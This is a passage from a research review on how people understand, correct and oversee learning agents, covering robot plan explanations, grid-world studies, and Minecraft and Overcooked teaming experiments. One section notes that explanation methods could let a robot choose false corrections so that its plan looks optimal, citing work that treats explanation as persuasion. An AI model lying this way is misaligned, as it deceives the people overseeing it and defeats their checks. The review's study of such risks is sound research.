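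The explanations were sometimes much shorter than a full list of the differences between the user's model and the robot's. In rover problems, one or two corrections out of ten were enough, but in logistics problems the program needed four or five out of five. The researchers simulated the users in these tests, creating their models by deleting random parts of the robot's model.

A minimal explanation can stop working when the user learns more. Fetch, a wheeled robot with an arm, must tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves, and tucking the arm also makes it crouch. A user who knows neither fact may be satisfied to hear that Fetch must tuck in its arm before moving. If they later learn that it must also crouch, the plan looks wrong again, because they think crouching is a separate action that Fetch has skipped. Chakraborti and colleagues define a second kind of explanation, which no further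 correction can undo. In this case, it is that Fetch must crouch before moving and that tucking the arm makes it crouch.

### Tests with people

Real users may not respond like the simulated ones. The method assumes that users can plan as well as the robot, and so will see that its plan is the best once they have the right facts. That is reasonable for a choice between two routes, but with a plan of several dozen steps, a user might accept every correction and still be unable to tell whether the plan is the best.

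In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study* (2018), the Arizona State group reports two studies. In the first, 22 participants, in groups of 12 and 10, explained plans themselves. In the second, 27 participants judged whether a robot's plans were optimal. They could request explanations and also answered questions about their trust in the robot.

The paper charts the share of correct judgments but doesn't give exact percentages. The second study can't show whether explanations help people catch mistakes, because all the plans were correct, so even someone who believed everything the robot told them would not have accepted a wrong plan.

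People also care about which corrections an explanation contains, but the original method counts every correction as equally important, so it treats two explanations of the same length as equally good. *Towards Understanding User Preferences for Explanation Types* (2019) found that people preferred explanations about the effects of actions. For Fetch, that would favour "tucking the arm makes it crouch" over a statement about what the robot needs before it can move. However, the ratings in the Ms. Pac-Man experiments showed that preferring an explanation is not evidence of better understanding.

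### When the robot does not know what the user believes

The program can't find the smallest set of corrections without knowing the user's model. Chakraborti and colleagues assumed this model was available, but acknowledged that in practice the robot would have to learn it. If the learned model includes the blocked corridor but the user doesn't know about it, the robot may explain something else and leave the user just as puzzled.

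One solution is to learn how people react to explanations without reconstructing what they believe. In *Model-Free Model Reconciliation* (2019), simulated users received some of the possible explanations and labelled each of the robot's steps as explicable or not. A simple decision tree could predict how explanations changed these labels. The researchers then recruited 45 online workers to test whether real people's reactions were regular enough to learn from, or varied too much even among people with similar backgrounds.

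The robot can also ask users what they believe. *On Model Reconciliation* (2022) describes a dialogue in which the robot offers an explanation, then learns about the user's beliefs from their response before trying again. This assumes that communication is perfect and that both are truthful. Model reconciliation might also help with reinforcement learning, but Baier and colleagues note that researchers have done very little to adapt it.

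### When the robot's own model is wrong

The second assumption is that the robot's model is correct, so corrections only move the user's model towards the robot's. *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* (2019) points out that a robot that had detected an error in its model would already have updated it.

Suppose somebody cleared the corridor an hour ago, but the robot's map still shows it as blocked. Like the delivery robot with the outdated risk estimate, this robot takes an unnecessarily long route. The user correctly believed the corridor was clear, but the robot tells them it is blocked. By the method's own standard, this explanation is complete because the 9-step route is now optimal in the user's model. But the user has replaced a true belief with a false one and accepted a route that is 4 steps longer than necessary.

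A user who has just walked through the corridor can recognise that the specific claim "The corridor is blocked" is false and report the error. *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming* mentions this possibility, and Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that users could negotiate with the robot and get it to update its own model. Even a user who has not been there can go and look. Users could do little with a bare assurance that the 9-step route is the shortest.

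An explanation includes only differences between the robot's model and the user's, so it leaves out any error they share. If both wrongly think the corridor is blocked, the detour won't surprise the user. Keeping explanations short can also hide errors. If the robot wrongly thinks the lift is broken but the lift doesn't affect the route, the explanation won't mention it, and a user who knows the lift works won't get the chance to say so.

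The same method could produce deliberate lies. Chakraborti and colleagues note that if corrections did not have to match the robot's model, the robot could choose false ones that made its plan look optimal. Chakraborti and Kambhampati develop this idea in *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?*, treating explanation as a form of persuasion. A lie about the corridor would look the same to the user as an honest mistake.

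### Testing a plan or accepting it

A written rule can help a person test a plan because the standard comes from outside the robot. If the user requires the robot to reach the storeroom within 7 steps, the 9-step route breaks the rule regardless of how the robot models the corridor. Model reconciliation helps a person accept a plan using the robot's own model as the standard, so it counts as successful when the user agrees that the plan is the best, even if the user is wrong.

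Rules and explanations could work together. The rule would alert the user to the detour, and the explanation would point them to the corridor, where they could check whether the robot or the rule needed changing. The corridor may really be blocked, in which case no route can meet the 7-step limit. A rule's usefulness also depends on how well people can judge it, and in both STL experiments they judged poorly.

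The experiments reflect the same difference in purpose. Half the rules in the first STL study were invalid, so the study could reveal people's tendency to approve invalid rules. A comparable test of model reconciliation would give the robot an outdated map in half the trials, let participants take extra time to check the corridor, and count how often they accepted the detour when the corridor was clear.

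## Grid worlds: correcting an agent and judging whether it improved

To correct an agent's mistake, a user has to find the cause, decide when to step in and what to teach, and then check whether the agent has improved. Researchers have studied these tasks mostly in grid worlds, which are simulated rooms or landscapes made of square cells. Grid worlds are small enough for researchers to control what goes wrong and calculate whether a change improved the agent.

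### Showing what the agent expected to see

End users usually can't retrain an agent, but they can often change its surroundings. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents an explanation that shows users what the situation would have had to look like for the agent to act as they expected.

The method uses a world model, a neural network that learns to predict the agent's next situation from its current situation and an action. Singh and colleagues added a reverse world model, which reconstructs the previous situation from the current one and the action that led to it. It learns from the same experience as the ordinary model, with the order of events reversed.

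Suppose an agent learned to make coffee in a kitchen where the stove stood by the door. Somebody moves the stove, and the agent walks to the door and gets stuck. The program produces an explanation in three steps:

1. The user names the action they expected, which is to use the stove.
2. The ordinary world model predicts the situation after that action.
3. The reverse world model works back from this prediction and draws the situation before it, with the stove by the door.

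By comparing the drawing with the actual kitchen, the user can see that the stove has moved.

Singh and colleagues tested the explanations with 70 people, who had to work out why agents failed to make coffee in a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft. The recipes were fictional, with ingredients such as lava, so that people couldn't rely on common sense to find the answer. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had changed one thing in the agent's surroundings. Everyone watched a video of the agent and saw four snapshots from it, but only 37 people also saw a picture from the reverse world model with each snapshot. Participants chose an object from a list of four and what had happened to it from another list of four, so a random guess had a 6% chance of being right.

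| What the researchers changed | Correct with explanation | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the recipe did not need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an object it needed | 86% | 33% |
| Obstructed an object it needed | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an object it needed | 84% | 42% |
| All scenarios | 65% | 27% |

The explanations made a significant difference in every scenario. The hardest scenario involved an object that should not have mattered. Removing it could disrupt the agent only if the agent had come to depend on it, perhaps as a landmark, and people had little reason to suspect that.

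People with explanations also reported a significantly lower workload and more satisfaction, and took about as long per scenario (3.6 minutes, against 3.7). They reported significantly more trust too, but it's unclear from the trial whether this trust was calibrated, because participants only saw agents that had run into trouble and had no successes to compare them with. At least one survey question was about "the tool", which some people may have read as the explanations rather than the agent.

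These agents were also unusually easy to explain. Singh and colleagues trained each one in a single fixed layout so that any change would confuse it. The generated pictures therefore showed something close to the original layout, and participants could treat the task as a spot-the-difference puzzle. An agent trained in hundreds of kitchens has no single layout to show. A useful follow-up would test how well people do with an ordinary picture of the training layout, which needs no reverse world model. The trial also ended at the diagnosis, so participants could not put the stove back and see whether the agent then made coffee.

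### When to take over

Sometimes an agent is about to do something wrong and there is no time to diagnose why. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (Menkes, Hallak and Amir, 2025) studies a person who watches an agent and can take control for a fixed number of steps, where each takeover incurs a penalty.

Suppose a self-driving car has an expected score of 10 points if the driver leaves it alone, and 14 if the driver takes over for the next stretch. If the penalty for taking over is 3 points, the driver gains 1 point by doing so. If taking over would only raise the expected score to 12, the driver loses 1 point. A driver who takes over too rarely lets the car follow a poor or even dangerous policy, while one who does so too often keeps incurring the penalty and gets little use out of the car.

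To decide well, the driver needs to know the agent's weaknesses in advance, so Menkes and colleagues first show people a few clips of the agent. A program chooses the clips by comparing many possible sets. For each set, it trains a simple model to imitate the agent from those clips alone, then tests how well the model predicts the agent's actions in other recordings. It picks the set whose model predicts those actions best.

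The test used a highway simulator rather than a grid world. The car drove well in three of the four lanes, but in the leftmost lane it could only repeat one action, either speeding up or slowing down. Each of the 160 participants watched five clips from either a high-scoring or a low-scoring set. They then saw pairs of paused scenes and chose the scene in each pair where they would take control. People who had watched the high-scoring set chose correctly more often. A gap that large would arise about 2% of the time if the choice of clips made no difference.

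Participants had to take over in exactly one scene of each pair, so they could not intervene too rarely or too often, and takeovers carried no penalty. The experiment shows that well-chosen clips help people recognise an agent's weak spot, but not that people then weigh the downsides of taking over sensibly.

One weakness of the scoring method is that it rewards clips that help predict any behaviour, even behaviour that doesn't matter. Menkes and colleagues give the example of a car that changes lanes needlessly on an empty road. They also found in a pilot study that people who saw clips with a collision tended to match the agent with other scenes that had collisions, regardless of its speed or lane changes.

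### Mistaking exploration for failure

Knowing when to step in is harder if the agent is still learning, because it may be making progress that its behaviour does not yet show. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) studied what people infer from watching such agents. After interviewing nine people, they showed 34 others videos of a cleaning robot on an 8-by-8 grid and a robot arm pushing a box of medication across a table. Participants saw each robot early, midway and late in its training, and wrote 816 answers about the robots' goals, knowledge, decision-making and learning.

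People's estimates of how much the robots had learned rose during training, broadly in line with the robots' real progress. Their explanations of what was happening were less reliable. In the interviews, for instance, people inferred that the agent wanted to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its rewards did not include safety.

Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Grounding Insight*, went back to these answers and found three common misreadings. Some people mistook exploration for randomness and concluded that the robot was not learning. Others overlooked gradual improvement, or thought that a single error meant the robot had lost what it knew. Still others thought it had the wrong priorities, such as caring mainly about avoiding furniture. The paper quotes examples of each misreading but does not report how often each occurred.

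People who called the moves random may have been partly right, because agents that learn by trial and error usually make some random moves to find out where they lead. But it was a mistake to conclude that the agent was learning nothing.

An agent can be learning before its behaviour visibly changes. The simulated cleaning robot in *Grounding Insight* moves each Q-value a tenth of the way towards its latest evidence, and its discount factor is 0.95. Suppose all its Q-values start at zero, and it keeps reaching the exit, worth 1 point, by the same route. After the first run, the last move has a Q-value of 0.1 and every other move still has zero. After the second run, the last move has 0.19, and the move before it has 0.1 × 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.0095. Each run gives one more move a nonzero value, working back from the exit, so the tenth move from the exit stays at zero until the tenth run. Somebody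 watching the robot set off would see no change before then, and might tell it to try something else just as its estimates were improving.

The videos also made gradual progress hard to see. The cleaning robot trained for 10,000 runs, but the video showed its behaviour only once every 500 runs.

Hilpert and colleagues propose a signal called "Insight", which a robot could express as an "Aha!" moment. It is the average size of the last five corrections to the robot's estimates. In simulations, it peaked before the robot began to earn visibly more reward. They have not yet tested it with people, who might misread it because it ignores whether a surprise is good or bad. The strongest readings came when the robot hit a vase.

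### What people try to teach

The 34 participants also said how they would help the robot in each video. *Teaching is a Process* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) analysed these 204 suggestions. People wanted to praise or punish the robot, correct particular movements, demonstrate a route, or give it information. Some chose to leave it alone so that it could learn for itself.

An agent that learns only from rewards can't use much of this advice. One participant wanted to "give it the ability to map the room", but a robot that accepts only a score can't use a map. Nobody could intervene, so the study records what people wanted to teach but not whether it would have worked.

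Even when an agent can use a lesson, people may not be teaching what they think they are. In *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (Richter, Wersing and Vollmer, 2025), 150 people taught a virtual robot a puzzle by showing it sets of coloured shapes. In one example, the teacher wanted the robot to recognise large pieces but showed it three small ones. A language model compared what each teacher said they wanted to teach with what the robot had learned, and the program gave the teacher feedback on the mismatch. This improved people's teaching significantly more than feedback on the robot's performance or no feedback.

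Correcting an agent might also help the user understand it. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) taught 39 people the policies of two grid-world robots. One group practised by correcting wrong routes and explaining the errors, such as a route that cut through mud as if the penalty for crossing it were smaller than it was. Another group predicted the robot's routes and explained their reasoning, and a control group only predicted. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they predicted new routes, either straight away or a day or so later. Narayan sees signs that explaining helped people remember the policies, but only 30 people took the later test, and the differences could easily be due to chance.

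### Four ways to show an update

Updating an agent from a person's feedback can make it worse, though people tend to assume that their feedback has helped. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025), Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat tested whether people can tell if an update improved an agent. They recruited 308 people online and analysed the results of 280, after excluding those who gave no relevant feedback or failed an attention check.

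The agent moved around a grid with coloured balls, lava and an exit. It gained 4 points for a blue ball and 2 for a green one. It lost 2 points for a red ball, 3 for stepping in lava and 0.1 for every step. Participants knew these values and played three practice games themselves.

Each of the five rounds began with the agent playing on one board. Participants went through its moves and, wherever they disagreed, gave the move they would have preferred. The program then picked a new policy that agreed as often as possible with all their corrections so far. The researchers warned participants that an update could improve the agent or make it worse, and showed it in one of four ways:

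- **No demonstration:** a message said that the agent had been updated, and the new policy took over automatically.
- **Same board:** the old and new policies played side by side on the board the person had just given feedback on.
- **Random board:** they played side by side on one of 18 prepared boards.
- **Most revealing board:** they played side by side on the board where their scores differed most.

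Everyone who saw a demonstration then chose which policy to keep. Solomon and colleagues counted a choice as correct if the chosen policy had the higher average score over the 18 boards.

The choice of board affects whether a person can tell that an update made the agent worse. Suppose the old and new policies both collect the blue ball on one board and reach the exit in 12 steps, which scores 4 − 1.2 = 2.8. On another board, the old policy walks around the lava in 16 steps and scores 2.4, while the new one takes 12 steps but walks through a cell of lava and scores −0.2. Someone who sees only the first board has no reason to reject the update.

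People who saw the most revealing board made significantly more correct choices than any other group. The gap was widest for updates that made the agent worse, which the first group rejected 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the same board again. These two groups did about equally well on updates that helped.

Seeing the same board again was better for the narrower task of judging whether the agent had improved on that board. When an update had helped there, 89.8% of choices were correct in the group that saw the same board, against 77.7% in the group that saw the most revealing board. But an agent can improve on the board where someone corrected it and get worse elsewhere. In the group without a demonstration, 74% of updates raised the score on the feedback board, but only 65% raised the average over all 18 boards.

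The published statistics show that the significance tests treated each person's several choices as independent, so the tests probably overstate the certainty a little. The 31-point gap for harmful updates is still large.

Despite this gap, participants' satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups. Average ratings were 4.98 for the same board, 4.90 for the most revealing board and 4.61 for a random one. The same-board group even agreed significantly more that the demonstrations helped them see how their feedback had changed the agent.

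### Letting the agent play

After the five rounds, participants decided whether they or the agent should play the next game. Their bonus depended on the score, so they had a reason to choose carefully.

People who had seen the most revealing boards let the agent play most often, but the evidence is weak. They differed significantly from the random-board group (p = 0.02), but not from the same-board group (p = 0.068) or the group without demonstrations (p = 0.078). The tests were one-sided, so p is the chance of a gap at least this large in the predicted direction if the demonstrations made no difference. Two-sided tests would roughly double all three values.

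Letting the agent play more often helps only if the agent is good enough. The most-revealing-board group ended with the best agents, which scored 9.77 on average, against 9.02 for the random-board group and 8.11 for the group without demonstrations. In the most-revealing-board group, people who let the agent play had significantly better agents than people who played themselves (p = 0.006). No other group showed this pattern, so people in this group seem to have relied on the agent more appropriately. But the right decision also depended on how well each person would have played, which the comparison doesn't account for. On average, people in every group rated the agent as less skilled than themselves.

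### Finding a revealing situation without knowing the score

Solomon and colleagues trained six policies before the experiment, each with different preferences about the balls and the lava. An "update" meant switching the agent from one policy to another, so the agent did not learn from the corrections in the usual way. Real updates may be subtler, and a random board would be even less likely to reveal an update that changes what the agent does only in a few rare situations.

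A bigger obstacle to using the method is that the program needed the scoring rule to find the most revealing board, and real users often can't write down exactly what they want from an agent. If they could, the program could calculate which policy was better without their help.

Showing the user only the board with the largest difference can also mislead them. If an update raises the agent's score by half a point on each of 17 boards and lowers it by 3 points on another, the agent improves by an average of about 0.3 points per board, but the user sees only the board where it got worse.

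In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2021) had already found a way to choose revealing clips without an outside score. Their program, DISAGREEMENTS, looks for situations where two policies choose different actions. One agent leads, and at every step the program checks what the other would do. When their choices differ, the program lets the second agent act for a few steps, records where it ends up, and then returns it to the leader's path. The agents then swap roles, because the leader determines which situations come up.

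Many disagreements are trivial. Two cars may overtake on different sides and end up in the same place. The program therefore compares the situations the agents reach, using both agents' Q-values rescaled to run from 0 to 1:

importance = |V(where the leader ends up) − V(where the other agent ends up)|

V is the sum of the two agents' highest Q-values in that situation. If these are 0.9 and 0.8 for the leader's position, and 0.3 and 0.4 for the other's, the importance is 1.7 − 0.7 = 1. The program shows the five most important disagreements, leaving out clips that overlap too much. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) uses the same kind of split, and also collects the situations where the two policies end up.

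Amitai and Amir compared their clips with those from HIGHLIGHTS, the program that summarises one agent at a time. Two good agents may act alike in their most important moments, so their separate summaries can look the same even if the agents differ elsewhere. In the first test, 74 people watched agents play Frogger, in which a frog has to cross a road and a river, and picked the better of each pair. They chose correctly significantly more often with DISAGREEMENTS than with HIGHLIGHTS for all three pairs. Many people who saw HIGHLIGHTS clips rejected the best agent, which scored about twice as much as the others, apparently because one clip showed it hopping back and forth between logs. The HIGHLIGHTS group was no less confident or satisfied than the DISAGREEMENTS group.

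In the second test, 45 people tried to identify what different highway-driving agents prioritized, such as speed or keeping their distance. People did significantly better with DISAGREEMENTS than with HIGHLIGHTS for one pair of agents, but mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of one agent happened to show it only in the bottom lane.

Part of the benefit in Frogger may have come from the display, since DISAGREEMENTS showed both agents on the same screen and HIGHLIGHTS used separate videos. But Solomon and colleagues showed both policies side by side on random boards as well as on the most revealing ones, and people judged updates significantly better with the most revealing boards, so the choice of situation matters too.

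DISAGREEMENTS, like HIGHLIGHTS, relies on the agents' own estimates, so it can miss a danger that neither agent has learned about. It also leaves out all behavior the policies share. If the old and new policies both walk into the same lava, no clip will show it. This shared mistake doesn't affect which policy is better, but a user deciding whether to let the new one play needs to know about it.

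## Minecraft and Overcooked: working alongside an agent in real time

In the grid worlds, people could study an agent's moves before correcting it. A human teammate acts at the same time as the agent and may have only seconds to work out what it is doing. Explanations take attention away from the shared task. The person and the agent also react to each other, so what the agent does next depends partly on the person.

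*Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (Paleja, Chang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Overcooked-AI, a research version of a video game in which two cooks make and deliver soups. One kitchen has a counter in the middle, and people like to pass ingredients across it. An agent from earlier research could not adapt to this. When a person put an ingredient on the counter, the agent stood still for about 80% of the remaining time, and the team scored nothing. The team scored 40 when the person adapted to the agent instead, by walking round the kitchen in the same direction as the agent, with each carrying their own ingredients.

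Agents can learn to adapt to people while people adapt to them. In *NestRL* (2026), 25 people played a cooking game with an agent trained for mutual adaptation and with a comparison agent. Performance improved from episode to episode with the first agent but stayed roughly flat with the comparison agent. People also reported a lower workload with the first agent.

### Three levels of awareness

Situational awareness is a person's grasp of what is happening around them at a given moment. Unlike a mental model, it has to keep up with events. Mica Endsley's 1995 model of it, which *Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* (2026) extends to teams with AI agents, has three levels. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2021), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, tested each level with questions about a game of Minecraft:

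- **Perceiving** what is there: how many pieces of wood are in the chest?
- **Comprehending** what it means: does the agent consider the wood in the chest when it makes a decision?
- **Projecting** what comes next: what will the agent do after its current action, if the human carries on as now?

In this game, a person and an agent build a house from 89 pieces. The agent gathers wood and stone, makes tools and planks, and leaves spare materials in a shared chest. Only the person can place pieces on the house. The person can't send the agent messages, but can see the game from the agent's position in a second window.

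The agent chooses its actions with small decision trees that the researchers wrote by hand. It uses one tree to guess what the person is doing from their behaviour. It uses another to pick its next action, based on this guess and facts such as the contents of the chest. This second tree changes as the house progresses through five phases. Each tree reaches an answer after at most two questions.

Paleja and colleagues compared two ways of disclosing this policy. The status display showed only the tree's current output, as a short phrase such as "Chop Birch Wood". The other display showed the whole tree and highlighted the branch in use.

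Forty-eight people watched about ten minutes of play with each display and about ten with no explanation. The game stopped every two minutes for questions on all three levels. Explanations made no significant difference to perceiving, probably because people could already see both players' screens. Both displays improved comprehending, the tree more than the status. Only the tree significantly improved projecting compared with no explanation.

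That pattern makes sense, because a status describes the present, while a tree also shows what would lead to a different action. But many of the comprehension and projection questions were about facts shown in the tree, so they partly tested whether people had read it. The participants also had plenty of time to read, since they were only watching.

### Faster novices and slower experts

In the second experiment, 30 people aged 18 to 23, all with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience, built the house themselves. They first built it alone, then with an agent, once with each display and once with no explanation, in random order. The researchers told them they would work with three different agents, but all three had the same policy.

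The times for building alone fell into two clusters, so the researchers called the 17 faster people experts and the 13 slower ones novices. The novices were still familiar with the game, so the results provide little evidence about people who have never played it.

Novices finished significantly faster with the status display than with no explanation or with the tree. The tree gave them no significant benefit over no explanation, although it had produced the best awareness scores in the first experiment. Experts took significantly longer with explanations (p ≈ 0.04). Experts who saw only the tree for the agent's actions were faster than those who also saw the agent's guess about the experts' behaviour.

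Paleja and colleagues suggest that the agent already behaved much as experts expected, so attending to the explanation hindered them more than it helped. Suppose a player glances at the display 40 times during a build, for 3 seconds each time, or 2 minutes in total. If this spares a novice four 45-second trips to fetch wood that the agent was already fetching, the novice saves 3 minutes and finishes the house a minute sooner. An expert who would have avoided three of those trips anyway saves only 45 seconds and finishes 75 seconds later.

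The experiment did not measure where people looked, so this account remains a hypothesis. According to the abstract, novices were prone to "cognitive overhead", but scores on the workload questionnaire did not differ significantly between the displays. The researchers also divided people into novices and experts after seeing their times, and the groups were small. Another experiment should set the dividing line in advance.

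The harm to experts was not visible in people's ratings. Participants as a whole rated the agent as more intelligent and a better teammate when it came with the tree than with no explanation, and the pattern was similar for novices and experts. The agent's policy was always the same, so the higher ratings cannot be due to a more capable agent. Trust also rose significantly with the tree, but only among people who did not see the agent's guess about their behaviour.

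Explaining after the game can avoid competing for the player's attention. *Enabling Rapid Shared Human-AI Mental Model Alignment via the After-Action Review* (Gu, Siu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for this, based on the same kind of military debriefing that the StarCraft researchers adapted. After a Minecraft mission, the person can replay it from either player's viewpoint and question a chatbot that uses GPT-4 and the agent's records. The chatbot's answers need checking too. Gu and colleagues cite a study in which a language model's explanations of a robot's logs were clear but not consistently accurate.

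### Editing the agent between rounds

The 2024 Overcooked study also provided explanation outside the game and let some participants change the agent. Each of the 50 participants played four rounds in each of two kitchens. In the first, a barrier separated the cooks, so they had to pass items across. In the second, they could work separately, but soups with both onions and tomatoes earned more than single-ingredient soups, which rewarded sharing.

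There were five groups of ten people:

| Group | Type of agent | What happened between rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | Decision tree | The person changed the tree and viewed the result |
| Retraining | Decision tree | The agent trained for five minutes using recent play, and the person viewed its tree |
| Reading | Decision tree | The person viewed the tree, which never changed |
| Hidden tree | Decision tree | The person saw nothing, and the tree never changed |
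| Neural network | Neural network | The person saw nothing, and the network never changed |

The trees used 13 yes-or-no facts about the kitchen, such as what each cook was holding and whether a pot was ready. Each branch ended in a leaf, which gave probabilities for actions such as "get an onion". Editors saw the tree on a screen, where they could add or remove questions, change which fact a question was about, and change the actions and their probabilities. A tree could be up to four questions deep, with at most 16 leaves, and editors could take as long as they liked.

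Suppose that when its hands are empty, the agent fetches an onion 80% of the time, even if a soup is ready. An editor could add the question "Is a soup ready?" and make the agent fetch a dish whenever the answer is yes. In the grid-world study of updates, by contrast, people corrected individual moves and a program chose a new policy to fit the corrections.

In the first kitchen, the neural-network group's best scores were significantly higher than every other group's. No group improved significantly between the first round and the fourth. Editors' scores tended to dip after the first round and recover later. Paleja and colleagues compare this to human teams, which often perform worse while members work out their roles, but four rounds are too few to establish the pattern.

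In the second kitchen, the editing and retraining groups improved significantly. By the final round, the neural-network group was still significantly ahead of the retraining, reading and hidden-tree groups, but not the editing group. With ten people in each group, the lack of a significant difference does not show that the editing group had caught up.

Editing did not suit everyone. In the second kitchen, people who were familiar with decision trees improved more than those who weren't. Ratings of the editing screen's usability varied widely, with a mean of 58 and a standard deviation of 28. Most participants were engineering students, so nurses or warehouse workers might get less out of the same screen.

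### Why the readable agent played worse

Before people played with them, the agents were tested with the simulated partners from their training. The neural networks averaged 403 points in the first kitchen and 295 in the second, while the tree-based agents averaged 315 and 171. Thirteen yes-or-no facts allow up to 2¹³ = 8,192 combinations. The tree for the first kitchen sorted these into two groups and the tree for the second into three, and each group had a single set of probabilities for the next action. A neural network can respond differently to many more situations, but a person cannot read its policy from a short list of questions.

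Paleja and colleagues trained trees with 256 leaves, because larger trees were easier to train, then removed branches that the agent could never reach. This made the trees short enough to read without changing how the agents played. The original trees were large enough to represent a stronger policy, but the training method failed to find one.

Part of the trade-off may therefore come from current training methods rather than from readability itself. In the first kitchen, several editors' teams beat the neural-network group's best score in the third and fourth rounds, using trees with no more than 16 leaves. These scores show that a team with a readable agent can score very well, but they do not prove that the edited agents were better than the network, because the person's play also contributed.

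The neural-network teams could also have scored higher. In the second kitchen, two simple programs that shared ingredients scored 408, compared with 306 for two that worked separately. All five groups scored well below 408. Paleja and colleagues argue that the network's training favoured working alone. About a third of its practice partners acted randomly, so the training did little to reward relying on a partner.

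### Explanations in text and speech

In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) tried to get explanations from a strong learned agent without first turning it into a small tree. Their Overcooked agent has two layers. A "manager" picks one of 12 subtasks, such as "pick up onion from dispenser" or "serve soup", and a "worker" makes the movements to carry it out. The manager's choice can be stated directly in a sentence, so the explanation comes from the process that controls the agent.

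In a pilot test with eight graduate students, a constant stream of these sentences overwhelmed people. The manager chooses again at every step of the game and often changes its mind. Fernandes and Sardinha therefore limited explanations to four triggers:

1. The person is in the agent's way ("Excuse me, I want to…").
2. The agent starts a subtask that is essential for progress, such as adding the last onion to a soup.
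3. The agent has travelled a certain distance since its last explanation.
4. The manager switches to a new subtask ("Now I'll…").

Messages had to be at least six seconds apart, so an 80-second session could include about 13. One group read the messages in a bar at the bottom of the screen, another heard them in a synthetic voice, and a third received no explanations. Each of the 38 participants played four sessions.

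| Explanation | People | Average score | Gain per session | Bond with the agent (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 125 | 4.6 | 4.65 |
| Text | 14 | 113 | 8.0 | 4.26 |
| Speech | 10 | 116 | 11.2 | 3.23 |

None of the differences in score or rate of improvement was significant. The study could reliably detect only large effects, so it can't rule out a moderate benefit or harm. Most participants were experienced gamers, and they scored lower with explanations, as the Minecraft experts did.

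If each score is an average over four sessions, the straight-line trends put the groups with explanations about 18 points behind the group without them in the first session and about 4 points behind in the last. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people adapt faster, but these groups may only have been catching up after a poor start, caused either by the messages distracting them at first or by chance differences between the groups. The shorter published version of the paper also gives the group without explanations a gain of 5.4 points per session rather than 4.6, which further weakens the evidence for faster learning.

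Workload did not differ significantly between text and speech. On a seven-point scale, average mental demand was 3.1 for text and 3.2 for speech. Some people in the text group didn't notice the messages until late in the experiment, and one noticed them only in the last session. For these people, the text condition was close to having no explanation.

Speech was harder to miss, but people who heard it felt a significantly weaker bond with the agent than either of the other groups did. The difference remained significant after the researchers corrected for testing 13 ratings. However, the shorter version reports no significant effects on any of the ratings, and only ten people heard the speech, so the result needs replication.

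Fernandes and Sardinha think that a spoken intention sounds like a promise, but the manager can drop a subtask immediately after the voice has announced it. One participant in the text group complained that, in the last two sessions, the agent repeatedly announced one action and then carried out another. The explanation accurately reported the manager's choice at that instant, which helped the person understand that choice but not reliably predict what the agent would do over the next few seconds, as they needed to.

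Some participants also wanted to influence the agent. One said that real coordination was impossible because they "couldn't tell it to act differently". Another wanted it to notice people's mistakes and say "Get out the way" instead of stating its own goal. The agent has no model of its partner's intentions, so it could not do this reliably if only its wording were changed.

### A better experience without a better result

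Fernandes and Sardinha cite a study, *Explanation and Coordination in Human-Agent Teams* (Harbers, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011), in which explanations improved people's experience but not the team's performance. A later chapter by the same researchers, *Explanation in Human-Agent Teamwork* (2012), describes the task. People and agents search rooms for coloured blocks and deliver them in a set order as fast as possible. They can't see one another, and they can see a room's blocks only from inside it. They can send messages about where they are, what they have found and what they plan to do.

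Harbers and colleagues expected explanations to help because people who know an agent's plans can avoid duplicating its work, and people who understand its reasons may trust it enough to act on what it tells them. They found that explanations improved the user's experience but did not always improve team performance.

Fernandes and Sardinha say that the 2011 paper attributed the lack of improvement to the mental effort of processing explanations. Another possible reason is that the explanations did not change what a teammate should do. If an agent announces that it is fetching the red block, a teammate already knows to look for the next block. Adding that red comes next in the sequence would make the agent's behaviour easier to understand, but everyone can already see the sequence on the screen.

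Explanations that show an agent's next moves may be more useful. Fernandes and Sardinha describe a 2024 system by Wang, Chen and Liu that predicted an Overcooked agent's next actions and showed them to its partner. They report that this improved coordination even though the agent was opaque.

### Separating the effect of reading from the effect of editing

Nobody could change the agent's policy in Minecraft, so if the novices' faster building was a real effect, it came from reading about the agent. In the 2024 Overcooked study, the reading group and the hidden-tree group had the same agent, so comparing them is the best test of reading alone. Seeing the tree did not improve scores.

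These results are compatible. The Minecraft novices saw a short phrase while they could still act on it, whereas the Overcooked players saw a tree between rounds. The tree gave only probabilities for the agent's next action, and it was so simple that players may have worked out the agent's habits without it. They may also have understood exactly what was wrong with the agent but been unable to do anything about it.

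The reading group gives the clearest comparison for the effect of editing, because it started with the same tree and also saw it between rounds. In the final round, editors scored significantly higher than readers in the second kitchen but not in the first. Editors had to read the tree to change it, so the study can't show whether they needed to understand it. Testing that would require another group that could give the agent orders such as "bring me tomatoes" without seeing its policy.

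Editors also had unlimited time to think about strategy, which may have improved their own play. Researchers could test this by secretly pairing some editors with the original agent in the last round. If those teams did as well as the teams with edited agents, the benefit would have come from the planning rather than the changes to the agent.

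## Sepsis treatment: doctors judging a sequence of doses

A wrong dose in intensive care is harder to detect than a mistake in a cooking game, where an agent blocking its partner is soon reflected in the score. The wrong dose may never be discovered, because a patient may survive despite it or die after receiving the best treatment available, and nobody can rerun the hospital stay with a different dose.

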